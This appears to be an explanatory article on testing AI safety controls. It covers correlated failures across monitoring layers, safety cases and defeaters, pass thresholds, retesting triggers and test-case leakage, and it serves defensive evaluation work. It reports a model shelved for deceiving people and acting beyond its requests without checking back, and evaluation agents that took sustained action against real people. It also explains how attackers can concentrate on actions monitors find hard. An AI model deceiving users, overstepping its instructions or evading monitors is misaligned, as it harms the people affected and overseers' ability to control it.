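A report can fit all this into a few lines. For example, it might say that four testers who had the source code spent 15 days on version 2.3 of a grader, made 900 attempts using 22 approaches, and succeeded twice, both times by the same route, while 196 of 200 honest submissions passed. This is much more useful to a reader than a statement that the testers found no critical problems.

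### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a layered system that combines alignment training, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful requests, and monitoring.

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. Multiplying the rates suggests that only 0.1 per cent get past all three.

Layers that rely on the same faulty input fail together more often than that. So do layers that share no parts, because an action that is hard for one to recognise will often be hard for the others. For example, 900 of 1,000 harmful actions might be easy to spot and 100 hard. If each layer misses 2 per cent of the easy ones and 82 per cent of the hard ones, it still misses 100 of the 1,000.

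| Layers passed | Easy actions | Hard actions | Total | Total from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 0.4 | 67 | 68 | 10 |
| Three | 0.01 | 55 | 55 | 1 |

The true failure rate is 5.5 per cent, 55 times the estimate. The second layer misses 68 per cent of the actions that get past the first, because most of those are hard. An attacker who learns which actions are hard will use only those, and 55 per cent will get through.

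For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of cases that both miss is m₁m₂ + c, where c is the covariance of their miss rates across cases. In this example, c is 0.0576, far more than the product m₁m₂, which is 0.01. If the layers are weak on different cases, c is negative and the share that both miss is smaller than m₁m₂.

Testers can avoid the problem by running every layer on the same cases, including those an earlier layer would have stopped, and counting the cases that all the layers miss. To support a claim that at most 0.1 per cent of cases get past all three layers, they would need about 3,000 cases with none missed by all three.

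### Safety cases and defeaters

Results like these are part of the evidence for a safety case, a kind of report that engineers in aviation and nuclear power write. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

A safety case for a coding agent might claim that the agent can't cause serious harm inside the company. That claim would rest on narrower ones, such as that the monitor catches dangerous actions in time for someone to stop them, and those would rest on the test results.

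A defeater is a reason why such an argument might fail. A successful attack on the monitor is a proven defeater. An attack route the testers never tried is also a defeater, and it stays open until somebody tests that route. A clean test result resolves a defeater only for attackers who are no better than the testers.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example safety case. The team reviewed defeaters from an earlier case, brainstormed others, and looked for more while drafting the new one, then sorted them by the part of the argument they threatened. Many would have defeated an argument that the model lacked the ability to do harm, but they mattered less here because the case relied mainly on controls. Relying on controls is reasonable, but it means they have to withstand a model that may well be able to do harm.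 Some defeaters remained open, which according to the paper is not in itself evidence that the case will fail.

Critics say that people who write safety cases start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for support, often on behalf of a company that wants to release it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) acknowledges that superficial arguments often undermine the evaluation of safety cases, and that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to make an argument look rigorous. It recommends recording each defeater's severity, the reasons for including or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgement. A reviewer can then check why someone dismissed a defeater, and reopen it if an assumption no longer holds.

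Good records don't ensure that anyone looks hard for defeaters, and brainstorming tends to produce objections that the writers can already answer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument, and the best way to test whether it is defensible is to have someone attack it. The attackers should gain nothing from the release.

OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before it continues any major reinforcement learning run, long before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

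### Fixing the threshold before the test

A developer should fix both the claim being tested and the pass mark before seeing any results. Companies have tried to do this in their policies for some years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

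The threshold should apply to the upper bound, not to the observed rate. Suppose a developer requires an attack success rate of no more than 1 per cent per attempt. A control that survives 300 attempts just passes, but one that survives 100 fails because its upper bound is 3 per cent, even though the observed rate is zero in both cases. Under this rule, a developer who tests too little can't release the system, whereas a rule based on the observed rate would make a short test easier to pass than a long one.

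If the control falls short, the developer can still release the system with limits that address the weakness the testers found. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who gets five attempts before a person reviews the account has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 87 per cent for 200 attempts. Limiting attempts works only if the attacker can't open more accounts, so the testers should try that too.

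Otherwise the developer can stop, repair the control and test it again, more than once if necessary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did something like this with its own work in 2026, after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations took sustained action against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. It made the changes and resumed most of the work around the start of October.

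Naming the conditions publicly made it harder for the institute to resume early. But the institute could meet all three by making changes that didn't work. A stricter commitment would also name an attack that the new controls have to withstand.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Sometimes the right decision is to withdraw the system. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and did more than people had asked without checking back with them.

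OpenAI gave up a launch only days or weeks away, so its internal standard evidently had some effect. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called it a cancellation. The difference matters because a developer that delays a model should say what it will change and which tests the model must then pass.

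In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection is fair, because a company that sets its own pass mark can also lower it, perhaps when a competitor is about to launch. If the company published the pass mark before the test and the score afterwards, outsiders could see whether that had happened, although the company would still have chosen the mark.

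A company that shelves a release must still decide whether its own staff may use the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal use that could let a model get round oversight. Staff and their agents can give a model access to valuable systems, so internal use needs a separate decision and a separate test of the controls.

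### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the control that was tested and the set of attackers it was tested against. The developer should decide in advance which events will make the result out of date and who has to act on them.

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may find routes that the old one missed, or behave in ways the monitor can't read | The whole control, with the strongest attacker available |
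| A changed control | A repair or new setting may open another route or block honest work | The changed layer, then all the layers together |
| A published exploit | Attackers no longer have to discover it | The exploit and variations on it |
| Drift in live data | The work or the system's behaviour has changed | Fresh cases from recent activity |

A change to a control can be easy to overlook. If a monitor runs on a language model and the supplier updates that model, the monitor has changed even though nobody at the developer edited it. A new prompt or a different alarm threshold also changes the monitor. The records should therefore identify the exact version of every part of the control, so that the developer can tell when a test result no longer applies.

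For live data, the developer needs to know how much variation is normal. Suppose a monitor usually flags 2 per cent of 10,000 tasks a week, or 200. If the tasks are independent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 14, so a count more than three standard deviations from 200, below 158 or above 242, would be a good reason to investigate. Real tasks often come in batches, which makes the normal range wider. A fall deserves as much attention as a rise, though people tend to notice it less, because the monitor may have started to miss tasks it should flag.

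A deadline for retesting is also useful, since attackers don't publish every exploit and some drift won't show up in the monitored metrics.

### How test cases wear out

The developer can't rely on rerunning the old cases, because they become easier over time. Someone may publish them, and a later model may be trained on them. Test records can also end up in training data by accident. Using the cases to guide repairs makes them less useful as tests, even if no model is ever trained on them.

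Suppose 20 per cent of attacks defeat a monitor. If 60 per cent of the test cases then leak into its training and it learns to stop all of them, the measured attack success rate will fall to 8 per cent, which is 20 per cent of the remaining 40 per cent. New attacks will still succeed 20 per cent of the time.

Testers can detect this by writing new cases of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the results. With 200 old cases and 200 new ones, this monitor would miss about 16 of the old and 40 of the new, a difference too large to be due to chance. Harder new cases would produce the same gap, so the testers should compare the difficulty of the two sets on a system that has seen neither.

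It also helps to keep some test cases out of published reports and away from the people who repair the control. Each use of these cases reveals a little about them, so a developer who uses them to choose between versions of a monitor needs to test the final version on cases that played no part in the choice.
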